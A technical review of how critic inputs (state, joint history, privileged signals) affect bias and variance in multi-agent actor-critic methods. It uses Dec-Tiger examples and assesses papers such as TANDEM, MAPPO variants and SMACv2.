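A state critic has a more basic problem, which is that for agents with memory the value it should learn may not exist. To define V(s), the reward expected from state s, one needs the probability Pr(a | s) that the agents take joint action a in that state. Their actions depend on their histories, so this probability has to come from

Pr(a | s) = Σ_h Pr(h | s) π(a | h).

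Pr(h | s) has a definite meaning only at a specified time step. For example, if two Dec-Tiger agents listen twice and then open a door, the probability that they listen when the tiger is on the left is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the third, so there is no single probability of listening given that state.

Baisero and Amato conclude that V(s) is in general ill-defined. A program can still train a network on states and rewards, but the network's targets depend on which time steps are in the recent batches, so they can keep shifting.

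Lyu and colleagues repair the definition by replacing Pr(a | s) with ρ(a | s), the discounted share of visits to state s in which the agents take action a. The discount factor gives later visits less weight. They also considered two simpler repairs, the long-run limit of the probability and its plain long-run average, but unlike the discounted share, neither always exists. For example, the average never settles if a policy repeats one action for a while, then another for longer, and keeps switching after ever longer runs.

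The repaired value is still biased. Suppose two histories support the same belief about the state but lead the agents to act differently. The agents will then generally earn different rewards, so V(h) will differ between the histories. The average of V(s) depends only on the belief, so it is the same for both histories and must be wrong for at least one.

For example, when the agents that listen twice start, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and the team's expected return is −16.175. If each agent then hears one sound from each side, the tiger is still equally likely to be on either side, but both agents are about to choose a door by tossing a coin, and the expected return is −57.5. Because the tiger's two positions are equally likely in both cases, the average of their state values is the same and cannot equal both returns.

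Baisero and Amato prove that the bias disappears if the policy is reactive and each observation corresponds to exactly one state. In that case the agent effectively sees the state, as the camera-guided robot arm nearly did.

A reactive policy is not enough by itself. Baisero and Amato describe an environment that is permanently in a "good" or a "bad" state, with equal probability. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent repeats its latest observation as its action and receives a reward of 1 whenever that action is "good".

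After one "good" observation, the good state has probability 2/3, and the agent is certain to earn 1 at this step. The state values also allow for the agent having just observed "bad", which would have had probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The state critic's average is therefore 1/6 too low at any discount factor. At 0.9, for example, it is 8.33, while the true value is 8.5.

### The state critic's error in Dec-Tiger

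The error is easy to calculate for the Dec-Tiger agents that listen twice. The true value of listening at the start is −16.175, of which −12.175 comes from opening the doors.

A state critic receives only "tiger-left" or "tiger-right". In each episode the agents visit the same state three times, listening on two visits and opening doors on the third, so ρ is 2/3 for listening and 1/3 for opening. Without discounting, the critic's value Q for listening must satisfy

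Q = −2 + (2/3) Q + (1/3)(−12.175),

which gives Q = −18.175. The error arises because the critic has no input that records how often the agents have already listened. Its value is the one that would be correct for an imaginary team that, at every step, listens with probability 2/3 and otherwise opens doors. Once that team has listened, it listens another two times on average before opening, so the estimate includes three rounds of listening where the real team has two.

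The error grows as the agents get closer to opening. On the second listen, the true value averages −14.175, but the state critic's value is still −18.175. For a policy that listens n times before opening, the state critic undervalues the last listen by 2n points.

For particular histories the error can be much larger. Lyu and colleagues consider a case where both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice and listen again. Whatever they hear next, both will then open the right-hand door, which is worth 19.93. Lyu and colleagues give this as the value of listening again, but that omits the penalty of 2 for listening, so the correct figure is 17.93. The state critic's value is still −18.175.

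Errors like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose the loss when both agents open the tiger's door were 54 instead of 50. Opening a pre-agreed door at once would then average −17 and listening twice would average −16.265, so listening would be better. But the state critic would assign listening a value of −18.265 and rank it below opening at once.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that errors in the values can produce errors in the gradient, although their numerical example contains a mistake. It compares the two critics' values for opening a door. Opening a door ends the episode, so both values equal the immediate reward and should be the same. The paper's probabilities give about −0.87 for the state critic, not the published 4.465. The theorem still holds, because the critics give different values for listening.

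Giving the state critic the time step as an input would correct its error about the number of listening rounds, but some error would remain. Baisero and Amato leave open whether values that depend on the state and the time step are unbiased, and in Dec-Tiger they can be biased. After one round of listening, such a critic's estimate is −14.175 whatever the agents have heard. The true value is −1.00 if both heard the same side and −52.67 if they heard different sides.

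### More information makes the updates noisier

History critics agree on the average update, but single updates can differ widely. The table shows the one-step quantity δ from the first round of listening, computed with accurate critics for the agents that listen twice. These agents always listen at the start, so listening there is no better or worse than their usual behaviour, and the correct average of δ is 0.

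| Critic | Both hear the true side (72.25%) | Both hear the wrong side (2.25%) | They hear different sides (25.5%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint-history | 13.2 | 13.2 | −38.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| History-state | 15.1 | −49.6 | −38.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| State | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

An agent that has heard the tiger on the left can't know whether its partner heard the same. The joint-history critic's estimate depends on what the partner heard, so the agent's update swings between a large gain and a large loss for reasons outside its control. These swings average out only over many episodes.

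Lyu and colleagues prove that this order holds generally for updates weighted by exact values of Q. The history-state critic's updates vary at least as much as the joint-history critic's, which vary at least as much as the local-history critic's. The proof splits the variance into a part that agent i's own history and action explain and a part that they don't. The local-history critic has only the explained part. Summed over the actor's parameters, and up to a constant factor, the joint-history critic adds

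E[ Var( Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ) · ‖∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i)‖² ],

which can't be negative. Replacing Q(h, a) with Q(h, s, a) adds a similar term for the uncertainty about the state.

The extra noise comes partly from the partners' actions and partly from their observations. In a guessing game used by Lyu and colleagues, each of two agents sees its own random bit and must guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong and otherwise gets nothing. No policy can do better than chance, and the local-history critic's value is always 0. The joint-history critic's value is 10 in a quarter of cases and −10 in another quarter, which gives it a variance of 50, and the agents can't learn anything from that variation. Adding more agents creates more such coincidences to average over.

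The table shows that a state critic's updates are not always noisier. But Lyu and colleagues prove that when the state values happen to be unbiased, the updates vary at least as much as with a joint-history critic, so a state critic can never be strictly better on both bias and variance.

These comparisons assume accurate critics, so they don't show that the local-history critic is always the best choice. It is usually the hardest to make accurate, because its network has to average over partners whose observations it never receives and whose policies keep changing. A critic that also receives the state can often learn faster and make smaller errors. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task, although its updates are the noisiest in theory.

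Baisero and Amato offer a conjecture about why the state helps at all. The gradient formula uses the value of the history, so the critic can't supply anything "more informative" than that. But a long history is difficult for a network to summarise. A state drawn at random from the agents' belief would work as a rough summary of what the history implies, and the true state is one such draw. If this is right, the critic would learn just as well from any other state drawn from the same belief, and the noise from the state should shrink as agents get better at gathering information, because their beliefs become more certain.

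### Subtracting a state value or relying on it

A critic is used in two ways, and the state causes bias in only one of them. A program can subtract the critic's estimate, then called a baseline, from the rewards that followed an action. It can also stop adding up rewards early and use the critic's estimate in place of the rest, which is called bootstrapping.

A baseline may depend on the state without causing any bias. Let b(s) be any function of the current state. Its contribution to agent i's average update is

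E[ b(s) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ]

= E[ b(s) Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i | h_i) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ]

= E[ b(s) ∇ Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i | h_i) ]

= E[ b(s) ∇ 1 ] = 0.

The first step averages over the agent's action while holding the history and the state fixed. This is valid because the action and the state are independent given the history, so the probability of a_i is still π_i(a_i | h_i) when the state is also known. The second step uses the identity π ∇ log π = ∇π. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0.

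The function b doesn't have to be accurate or even estimate a well-defined value. If a program adds up all the rewards until the end of the episode and subtracts V(s), a poor V(s) makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct.

Bootstrapping replaces the rewards that actually followed with the critic's estimate for the next state, s′, as in the one-step quantity δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). The term −V(s) is still a harmless baseline, but V(s′) is part of the action's value, so an error in it changes how that action compares with others.

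Dec-Tiger shows the difference after one round of listening. The team's expected reward is −12.175 if both agents now open the doors opposite the sounds they heard and −14.175 if they listen again, so opening is better by 2. The repaired state value V(s) is −16.175 at every step. Subtracting it from the full rewards gives 4 for opening and 2 for listening, so opening is still better by 2.

With bootstrapping, opening still scores 4, because the episode ends and there are no later rewards to estimate. Listening scores −2 − 16.175 + 16.175, or −2. Opening now leads listening by 6 rather than 2, because the error affects only listening, whose score includes the critic's estimate of later rewards.

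### What this means for MAPPO

MAPPO lies between these extremes. It adds up the one-step quantities with declining weights,

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step quantity remains, and the method relies fully on bootstrapping. At λ = 1 all the intermediate estimates cancel, which leaves the full observed reward minus V(s_t), so a state critic causes no bias.

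In the Dec-Tiger example, listening a second time scores −2 + 4λ on average. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, this is 1.8 instead of the correct 2, so the bias is small. It can be much larger when an agent uses information long after gathering it. If an agent reads a sign and benefits 50 steps later, the weight on that late step is 0.95^50, or about 8%, even before discounting. Most of the credit for reading the sign must then come from the critic's estimates, but a state critic's estimates don't change when the agent reads it.

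Anyone assessing agents trained with MAPPO therefore needs to know both the value of λ and the critic's inputs. Published descriptions differ on what those inputs are.

A recurrent critic that receives only a sequence of states is an intermediate case. It can count how many steps have passed, but it has no record of what the agents observed. Adding the agents' histories to the critic's inputs removes the bias at any λ, if the critic is accurate. Setting λ to 1 removes the bias without changing the inputs, but makes the updates noisier. It also works only if the program collects whole episodes, because a program that cuts an episode short usually fills in the missing rewards with the critic's estimate.

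MAPPO's updates do not exactly equal the policy gradient, whatever inputs the critic receives, because clipping the probability ratios and reusing each batch several times also change the average update.

### Do privileged critics teach behaviour that agents cannot reproduce?

In Proposition 1 of *TANDEM*, Saleh Abadi and colleagues make two claims. The first is that agents with local information generally can't match a team that acts on the state. This is correct, and Dec-Tiger illustrates it. The second is that a central critic's advantages are noisy and steer the actors towards the behaviour of that better-informed team. The evidence for the second claim is a short proof sketch.

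The claim about noise agrees with the variance theorems, but the claim about steering conflicts with the results on history critics. Lyu and colleagues point out that an accurate joint-history critic gives the same average update as a local-history critic, so it can't steer the actors towards a policy that only a central controller could carry out.

The disagreement is about whether an actor can respond to information that appears only in its updates. Suppose that neither Dec-Tiger agent has heard anything and both open the left door. The critic's value is 20 in the half of episodes where the tiger is on the right, and −50 in the other half. An actor that followed a team that knew the tiger's location would open the left door only when the tiger was on the right. But the actor's input is the same in both cases, so it has only one probability of opening the left door, and both updates change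 that probability. The average value across these updates is −15, which is what the choice is worth to a team that has heard nothing.

In a small batch, the tiger may happen to be on the right most of the time, and the actors will then shift towards favouring the left door. This noise averages out with more data. Copying an informed teacher fails for a different reason, because the training target is the action the informed team would choose.

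The theorems about history critics don't cover *TANDEM*, whose critic receives only the state. The bias of such a critic partly resembles what Saleh Abadi and colleagues fear. The repaired state value is correct for an imaginary team whose choices depend on the state but not on anything its members have heard. If that team skips a round of listening, its later choices are just as good, so it has no reason to gather information. A team that knows the state has no reason to either.

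A state critic used for bootstrapping can therefore discourage agents from gathering information they need. This fault is narrower than the one the proposition describes, since the critic doesn't train the actors to choose doors as if they knew where the tiger was. A designer can avoid it without removing the privileged information, either by giving the critic the histories or by using full observed rewards.

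*TANDEM* addresses this by computing a second, local advantage from the critic's partial-view estimates. It uses the local advantage alone when its sign matches that of the central advantage, and mixes in the central advantage when the signs differ. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that when the signs always agree, their method adds no bias relative to training on the local advantage alone.

But the local advantage may also be biased. It depends on the agent's current observation, not its history, a limitation the researchers chose deliberately. In tasks that require memory, it can be wrong in the same way as a state critic, because it gives the same estimate for an agent that has gathered the necessary information and one that hasn't.

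### Privileged signals other than the full state

Designers often have some privileged information but not the complete state. A laboratory might add a second camera during training, or measure the exact position of one object. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proves that a critic can use any such signal without biasing the gradient, as long as it also receives the history.

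Let i be a signal whose probability depends only on the current state. It may be partial or noisy. The critic's value is Q(h, i, a), the expected future reward given the history, the signal and the action. Since the agent chooses its action from the history alone, the action carries no further information about the signal, and averaging over the signal gives

E[ Q(h, i, a) | h ] = Q(h, a).

Substituting this into the policy gradient shows that the average update doesn't change. The earlier theorem for history-state critics is the special case in which the signal is the whole state. A critic that receives the history and a useless random signal is also unbiased, so the general theorem doesn't help a designer choose between signals.

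Ebi and colleagues prove the theorem for a single agent, but the same steps work for a team if the joint history replaces h, because the team's joint action is still independent of the signal given that history. The steps also work for a critic that receives one agent's local history and a signal, because that agent's action depends only on its own history.

One permitted signal is the action that an expert with full knowledge of the state would take. In Dec-Tiger, this is "open the right-hand door" whenever the tiger is on the left. Copying such an expert fails, but a critic can safely use the expert's advice alongside the history, because the advice only helps it predict how much reward the actual agents will earn.

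The choice of signal affects how easily the critic learns. On average, knowing the signal never increases the variance of the total future reward after a given history, so a good signal can give the critic a less noisy target. Ebi and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee an easier learning problem. They propose one test of a signal's usefulness that a designer can run before training, and another that measures afterwards how much the signal improved the critic's predictions.

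The proof requires the signal to be independent of the action the agent is about to take. A programming error that records the signal one step too late can break this requirement. In the extreme case, the signal would reveal the full reward that followed the action. A baseline equal to that reward would make every update zero, so the actors would learn nothing.

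## Checking whether critics with extra information produce better agents

Giving the critic inputs that avoid bias doesn't guarantee better agents, because the theorems assume an exact critic and real training only approximates one. Extra information can make the critic accurate sooner, but it can also add noise to the actors' updates. Which effect is larger depends on the task, so designers have to test it.

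### Why a noisier critic can still help

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the Morning Game, in which two agents make breakfast. One chooses cereal or pickles, and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing.

A central critic that receives both choices learns quickly, because cereal with milk earns 3 every time. A local critic receives only the first agent's choice. If the partner chooses at random, cereal earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the local critic needs many samples to estimate the average of 1.5. It also has to relearn whenever the partner's behaviour changes. If the partner starts choosing milk 90% of the time, the average for cereal rises to 2.7, while the central critic's four values stay the same.

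The actor's updates show the opposite pattern. A trained local critic values cereal at 1.5 every time, while a central critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on the partner. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, both critics' values for cereal approached 3, which is correct once the partner reliably chooses milk. The central critic's values varied more, even late in training.

The variance theorems don't cover another benefit of extra information, which is that a better-informed baseline removes more of the luck from observed rewards. The theorems compare updates weighted by exact values of Q, whereas methods such as MAPPO rely largely on observed rewards minus a baseline.

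The table below shows the size of this effect in Dec-Tiger, at the second listen of the agents that listen twice and then open a door. The program adds up all the rewards that followed that listen and subtracts an accurate baseline.

| Baseline | Standard deviation of the number that weights the update |
|---|---|
| Local-history | 52.4 |
| Joint-history | 47.3 |
| History-state | 46.4 |

This order is the reverse of that for the one-step quantity δ. Extra information therefore reduces noise when the program relies on observed rewards, but adds noise when it relies on an accurate critic's estimates. Bootstrapping with an accurate local critic gives the least noisy updates, but that critic is usually the hardest to train.

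### The error that a state-informed critic removes

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) bounds the critic's error after a limited amount of training. The paper considers a single agent whose memory is an agent state z, a summary of its history (such as a list of the last few observations) that it updates after each observation.

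Such a summary can cause aliasing, where histories that imply different beliefs produce the same z. Suppose an agent in Dec-Tiger has heard two sounds but remembers only the latest, which came from the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 85% given that memory alone, but 97% or 50% given the full history, depending on the first sound. On average, the belief based on memory differs from the belief based on the full history by 18 percentage points.

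Lambrechts and colleagues compare a critic Q(z, a), which has only the agent's memory, with a critic Q(s, z, a), which also receives the state. Each learns by bootstrapping from its own estimate m steps later. For the critic without the state, the root-mean-square error is at most

ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias.

The term ε_td comes from limited training. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. The term ε_app reflects the best fit that the critic's mathematical form allows, and ε_shift reflects the difference between the situations in which the critic learns and those from which it bootstraps. The last term is

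ε_alias = (2 / (1 − γ)) · ‖ E[ Σ_k γ^{km} ‖b̂_{km} − b_{km}‖ | z_0 ] ‖.

Here b is the belief given the full history, and b̂ is the belief given only the agent's memory. The inner bars denote the distance between the two beliefs, such as the 0.18 above, and the outer bars denote the root mean square of that distance over agent states.

For the critic that receives the state, ε_alias is zero. Bootstrapping works only if the critic's inputs contain everything that affects what happens next. The agent's memory z fails this condition on its own, because the next observation also depends on facts the agent has forgotten. The state s and memory z together meet it, as do the state and the full history.

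This result shows where an error comes from, but not how large it is. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. Yet ε_alias would be 3,600 if the two beliefs differed by 0.18 at every step and the critic bootstrapped after one step. The remaining terms can also differ between the two critics, because Q(s, z, a) may be easier or harder to fit than Q(z, a).

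A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy with the same memory. Adding the state removes the aliasing error here too, along with a separate term for the agent's imperfect beliefs. But another term may grow, as Lambrechts and colleagues point out. The algorithm they study finds its update by fitting the critic's advantages with a function of z and a, and no such function can match variation that comes from the state. The squared error of the best fit is

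(squared error without the state) + E[ Var( A(s, z, a) | z, a ) ],

so it can never be smaller than before. The added variance is the same kind of noise that the variance theorems describe.

The theorems cover a single agent with a fixed rule for updating its memory and a critic that is linear in the features of its inputs. They also assume that every policy during training keeps visiting whatever the best policy would visit. Most deployed agents instead use a recurrent network to learn what to remember. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that aliasing still occurs in these agents, especially before the network has learned to remember anything useful. If so, giving the critic the state should help most early in training.

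### When the number of samples grows too fast

Cai and colleagues found that the plain method, an actor-critic whose critic receives the privileged state, can need super-polynomially many training samples, which means the number grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. An unbiased gradient therefore does not guarantee that training will finish in a reasonable time.

Their remedy uses the simulator's states to learn an approximate belief about the state for each recent history. The actor's update then averages the critic's values over the possible states, weighted by this belief, whereas the plain method uses the value of the state that occurred. The averaging removes the noise that the state would otherwise add.

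The new method needs only polynomially many samples, but its computing time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like n^{log n}. For n = 1,000 and a base-2 logarithm, that is about 10^30, compared with 10^9 for n³. The guarantee also requires the problem to be "observable", meaning that different beliefs about the state must predict noticeably different observations. Listening in Dec-Tiger meets this condition. An agent that is 50% sure the tiger is on the left expects to hear it there half the time, while one that is 97% sure expects to hear it there 83% of the time.

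Cai and colleagues note that, without some such condition, finding the best policy remains PSPACE-hard even if the simulator reveals every state at the end of each episode. They extend their guarantees to several agents in a model where the agents may share some of their information while acting, which the Dec-Tiger agents can't do.

### Comparing critics across many tasks

Lyu and colleagues ran the broadest experimental comparison, testing critics on small matrix games, StarCraft combat, the particle worlds and grid worlds. They trained each method 50 times on the Climb Game, 40 times on the guessing game described earlier, and 20 times on each task in their main comparison of local and joint-history critics.

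Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between the critics on most tasks. The joint-history critic did worse than local critics in Dec-Tiger and in a grid world called Cleaner. They attribute such results to noisier updates, which do the most harm in tasks that reward stable policies. Dec-Tiger is an extreme case because the team loses 100 points if one agent departs from the plan and opens the wrong door.

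In Move Box, another grid world, agents trained with a state critic escaped a poor solution. This doesn't show that the critic's values were right. Agents can get stuck in such a solution even when their updates are correct, as in the Climb Game, and a biased or noisy update may push them out by accident. The same error could push agents away from a good solution in another task.

The history-state critic performed best overall, which supports Lyu and colleagues' choice of it as the default. They advise against state critics where agents must actively gather information, and recommend local critics where central training is impractical.

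The many small differences are weak evidence that the choice of critic doesn't matter. Lyu and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks often hide very little from the agents, and a critic's bias has little effect in such tasks.

### Choosing which privileged signals to use

A designer who can measure dozens of extra quantities in a simulator can give the critic any of them alongside the history without introducing bias, so the designer needs another way to choose among them. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests.

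One test runs before training. A random policy plays some episodes, and regression models learn to predict the future reward G and the signal i from the history and the action. The test then examines what the models failed to predict, the residuals

e_G = G − E[G | h, a] and e_i = i − E[i | h, a].

If the residuals depend on each other, the signal carries information about future reward that the history lacks. To check whether the link could be due to chance, the program shuffles the reward residuals between episodes 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. A signal can fail this test and still be informative, because the test does not detect some forms of dependence.

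The other test measures the benefit directly by training one critic with the signal and one without, then comparing their squared errors on new episodes.

Ebi and colleagues tried both tests in a synthetic environment with 20 states, each described by five numerical features. The agent observed only features 1 and 2, while the reward depended almost entirely on features 4 and 5. The table below shows averages over ten runs for some of the signals. The last column is the area under the learning curve, which is higher when agents learn faster or reach higher rewards.

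| Features the critic received besides the history | p-value before training | p-value from prediction errors | Area under the learning curve (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 106 |
| 1, 2 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 107 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 108 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 110 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 123 |
| All five | 0.04 | 0.07 | 119 |

The signal containing the two features that mattered did best on both tests. Agents whose critic had this signal also learned better than agents whose critic had only the history, although the gain of 17,000 is about one standard deviation between runs. The signal's lead over the full state is too small to distinguish from chance.

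The results of adding features individually are a reason to be cautious about relying on the tests. Adding feature 4 alone improved the critic's predictions, but the agents learned hardly any better than without it, so a signal can make a critic more accurate without producing better agents. The test before training would also often have missed features 4 and 5 if a designer had tried them one at a time.

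Ebi and colleagues also trained agents 20 times on each of twelve benchmark tasks, using privileged signals they defined for each task. In Car-Flag, a navigation task, the critic with the chosen signal beat critics that used the history alone, the state alone or both. In Heaven-Hell, another navigation task, it did slightly worse than the critic that used both history and state.

The results also varied across the six memory and control tasks. In Position Cart Pole, the history critic did not converge within two million steps, while both critics with privileged information did well. In Repeat First, the history critic did best. In Concentration, the critic with the full state did poorly, probably because most of the state was irrelevant.

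For these six tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the best-performing version of their signal, which makes the method look better than a designer could expect from choosing a single version. The experiments do support their more modest conclusion that a few relevant measurements can be as useful as the full state.

### How TANDEM reads one critic in two ways

The critic in TANDEM is a transformer, a network that accepts a varying number of items. It receives one item for each agent, one for each task and one for the overall situation. The global reading uses all of these, while the local reading uses only the items that a given agent can observe. Both readings learn to predict the same return, which the program estimates with the global reading.

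Each reading yields its own advantage, A^G for the global reading and A^W for the local one. A "gate" χ decides how to mix them:

χ = tanh( max(0, −A^G·A^W) / D ),

A = χ·A^G + (1 − χ)·A^W.

D measures how much the product A^G·A^W typically varies within the batch. When A^G and A^W have the same sign, χ is 0 and the gate is closed. If A^G is 2, A^W is −1 and D is 2, then χ is about 0.76 and the mixed advantage is about 1.3, so the update encourages an action that A^W alone would have discouraged.

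Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains. In Discovery, agents with short-range sensors look for targets. In Sampling, agents with noisy observations collect value from an unknown field. In Wildfire, firefighters put out fires on a small grid, where new fires can start and agents leave the team when their suppressant runs out.

Each domain has two setups in which the critic receives more information than the agents, and a control that removes this gap or, in Discovery, most of it. All methods trained for 1.2 million steps, and the trained actors then ran in 100 new simulated worlds without the critic.

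| Setup | MAPPO | TANDEM | TANDEM with the gate always closed | TANDEM without the local reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, small | 2.63 | 3.70 | 3.81 | 4.12 |
| Discovery, larger | 5.48 | 6.91 | 7.14 | 8.78 |
| Discovery, control | 5.99 | 6.29 | 6.72 | 6.23 |
| Sampling, noise 0.1 | 37.42 | 38.87 | 40.32 | 40.57 |
| Sampling, noise 0.2 | 31.68 | 37.79 | 36.71 | 36.41 |
| Sampling, control | 39.19 | 41.16 | 41.16 | 41.16 |
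| Wildfire, open | 251.5 | 290.1 | 272.6 | 287.4 |
| Wildfire, more open | 315.3 | 306.6 | 309.8 | 312.7 |
| Wildfire, control | 42.40 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |

TANDEM had a higher average than all six comparison methods on eight of the nine setups, and on five of those eight it beat every method significantly. Some of these methods were weak comparisons. In both open Wildfire setups, QMIX, a well-known method that splits the team's value among the agents, scored −60, the result of letting every fire burn out. MAPPO is a more informative comparison because TANDEM uses the same kind of policy update.

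### Does the gate explain TANDEM's results?

Saleh Abadi and colleagues attribute TANDEM's better results to the information gap, arguing that its actors learn from the global reading only where the local view is misleading. Several of their own results count against this explanation.

In the Sampling and Wildfire controls, the two readings contain the same information, so the gate never opens. TANDEM still beats MAPPO, by 5% in Sampling and 13% in Wildfire. With a gap, its lead is about the same, at 4% in the milder Sampling setup and 15% in the first open Wildfire setup, so something other than the gap must account for much of the lead in these two domains.

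Saleh Abadi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference in the controls to the critic's architecture. That is plausible, since MAPPO's critic was a much simpler network that gave one value for the whole team, while TANDEM's gave a separate value for each agent. But the actors differed too, so the controls can't isolate the critic's contribution.

The last column of the table is an even more direct test. In that version both readings receive the full state, so the actors learn only from a central critic. It beat MAPPO on the same eight setups as TANDEM did, and it was significantly better than TANDEM on the larger Discovery map, although according to the explanation this change should hurt performance. Forcing the gate fully open, so that the actors use only the global advantage, gave an even higher score on that map, 9.10. Discovery is also the domain with the widest measured gap between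 the two readings.

Closing the gate permanently should also hurt performance wherever the local view is misleading. It made a significant difference in only one of the nine setups, the first open Wildfire setup, where the score fell from 290.1 to 272.6. In the more open version, where fires start and spread at different rates, the average score rose slightly. The statistical correction covers the comparisons within each setup but not across all nine, so one significant result is weak support for the gate.

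In Discovery, the local reading predicted only 4% to 6% of the variation in returns, but actors trained on it alone did about as well as those trained with the full method. A simpler explanation may be that TANDEM uses λ = 0.95, so its advantages rely mostly on observed rewards and a poor critic does limited harm. A more accurate critic still helps by removing noise, which would explain why the global reading did better.

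Saleh Abadi and colleagues also trained each method only once per setup, with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), which weakens every comparison in the table. Their significance tests show that one trained team outperforms another on new worlds, but not that the method would usually produce a better team. Sharing a seed doesn't give the methods equal luck, because networks of different shapes start with different weights and soon take different actions.

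The actors in these tests were also reactive, so the experiments don't show how the method performs when agents need memory. The results suggest that TANDEM's architecture and training settings work well in these domains, but not that switching between two readings is the reason. Saleh Abadi and colleagues name a comparison with matched architectures as a next step. It would need several training seeds to establish whether the switching explains the results.

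### Critics that see teammates from outside the team

In ad hoc teamwork, agents have to cooperate with partners that their developers don't control, such as robots from another manufacturer. During training, a simulator can reveal what those partners observed and did. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the critic should receive this information.

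Let h^c be the histories of the controlled agents and h^u those of the others. McAlinden and colleagues prove that the critics V(h^c) and V(h^c, h^u) both give unbiased advantages, for the same reason that a baseline may depend on the state.

The effect on noise depends on the action. In their example, two controlled agents and four others each output 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all six outputs match. The four others are equally likely to be a "mostly 0" group, whose members output 0 with probability 0.9, or a "mostly 1" group, whose members output 1 with probability 0.75.

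Suppose the controlled agents both output 0 with probability 0.8, and otherwise both output 1. For the choice of 0, the variance of the advantage is 0.221 if the critic's input doesn't identify which group is present, and 0.124 if it includes the outsiders' histories, which do. The informed baseline is high when the team is likely to match on 0 and low when it isn't, so subtracting it removes much of the variation due to chance.

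If the controlled agents instead choose 0 only 20% of the time, the informed critic makes the advantage of that choice noisier. The baseline mostly reflects how well the agents do when they output 1, which is the wrong comparison for this action. McAlinden and colleagues give the new variance as 0.281, but the probabilities and rewards in their example give 0.265. Both are higher than 0.221.

They conjecture that the informed critic usually reduces noise on average, because it helps most with the actions that agents choose most often. For full observed rewards and exact critics, this follows from the law of total variance. Averaged over the agents' own choices, the reduction in variance is

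Var( V(h^c, h^u) | h^c ),

which can't be negative. If the example lasts one step, the average reduction is 0.053 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. With bootstrapping the guarantee no longer holds, because the estimates of later rewards also vary with the outsiders' histories.

The experiments used two existing training methods, POAM and MAT, and added the outsiders' histories to each method's critic. In the matching game, agents with the informed critic approached the best policy much faster. In Stag Hunt, where agents can catch hares alone but need a partner to catch a stag, MAT agents with the informed critic earned 0.20 to 0.50 more on average, depending on the partner type. The difference was significant for three of the four types.

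In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, POAM agents trained with the informed critic earned between 0.54 and 1.00 more with each of five types of partner, and all five differences were significant. MAT agents showed no significant difference.

These results support giving the critic the outsiders' histories, but the p-values may overstate the evidence. McAlinden and colleagues tested every pairing of a trained team with a set of partners, and pairings that share a trained team are not independent. They don't state how many teams they trained.

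MAT uses one central policy for all the controlled agents, so only the POAM results concern decentralised agents, which choose their actions separately.

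## Choosing test tasks that require agents to infer hidden facts

Many comparisons between critics find no difference, probably in part because the test tasks hide too little from the agents. This weakens any test of agents that have to cope with hidden facts. If an agent can score highly using only its latest observation, the score doesn't show whether it can remember or infer anything.

Suppose two teams play Dec-Tiger, and each listens three times before opening a door. In one team the agents follow only the last sound they heard, while in the other they follow the majority of the three. If hearing were perfect, both teams would always open the safe door and score 14, so their scores would not distinguish them. At the usual accuracy of 85%, the team that follows the last sound averages −18.175 and the team that follows the majority averages 0.05.

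### Tasks in which the latest observation is nearly enough

A task can hide a lot from agents without rewarding memory. Lyu and colleagues give the example of Meeting-in-a-Grid, where two agents try to meet but neither can see the other. The best plan is to walk to a pre-agreed square and wait, which takes no memory. In Find Treasure, one agent must stand on a trigger to hold a door open while the other goes through. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, but its history contains nothing useful.

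The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a popular set of combat scenarios in which each agent controls one unit and sees only the units within a fixed distance. Lyu and colleagues found that in some of these scenarios, distant units rarely affect what an agent should do, so hiding them makes little difference.

This explains why state critics look harmless on SMAC. If the agents respond only to their present surroundings, different histories that lead to the same state have nearly the same value, so a critic that ignores the histories loses little accuracy. The state is also compact, whereas a history contains redundant details the network must learn to ignore. When Lyu and colleagues ran COMA with different critics on SMAC, the state critic did best in most scenarios. That result does not carry over to tasks in which agents must gather information and use it later.

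### Policies that ignore their observations

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether SMAC agents need to observe anything. They trained policies whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the time step, so each policy could only learn a schedule of actions. The critic still received the full state during training. A schedule is enough when the starting state and the environment's rules contain no randomness, because the same actions then always have the same results.

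On several maps, including 2s3z, clock-only policies trained with MAPPO matched policies that had full observations. They did worse on maps such as 8m_vs_9m but still won often. There were only four maps on which neither MAPPO nor QMIX could train a good clock-only policy.

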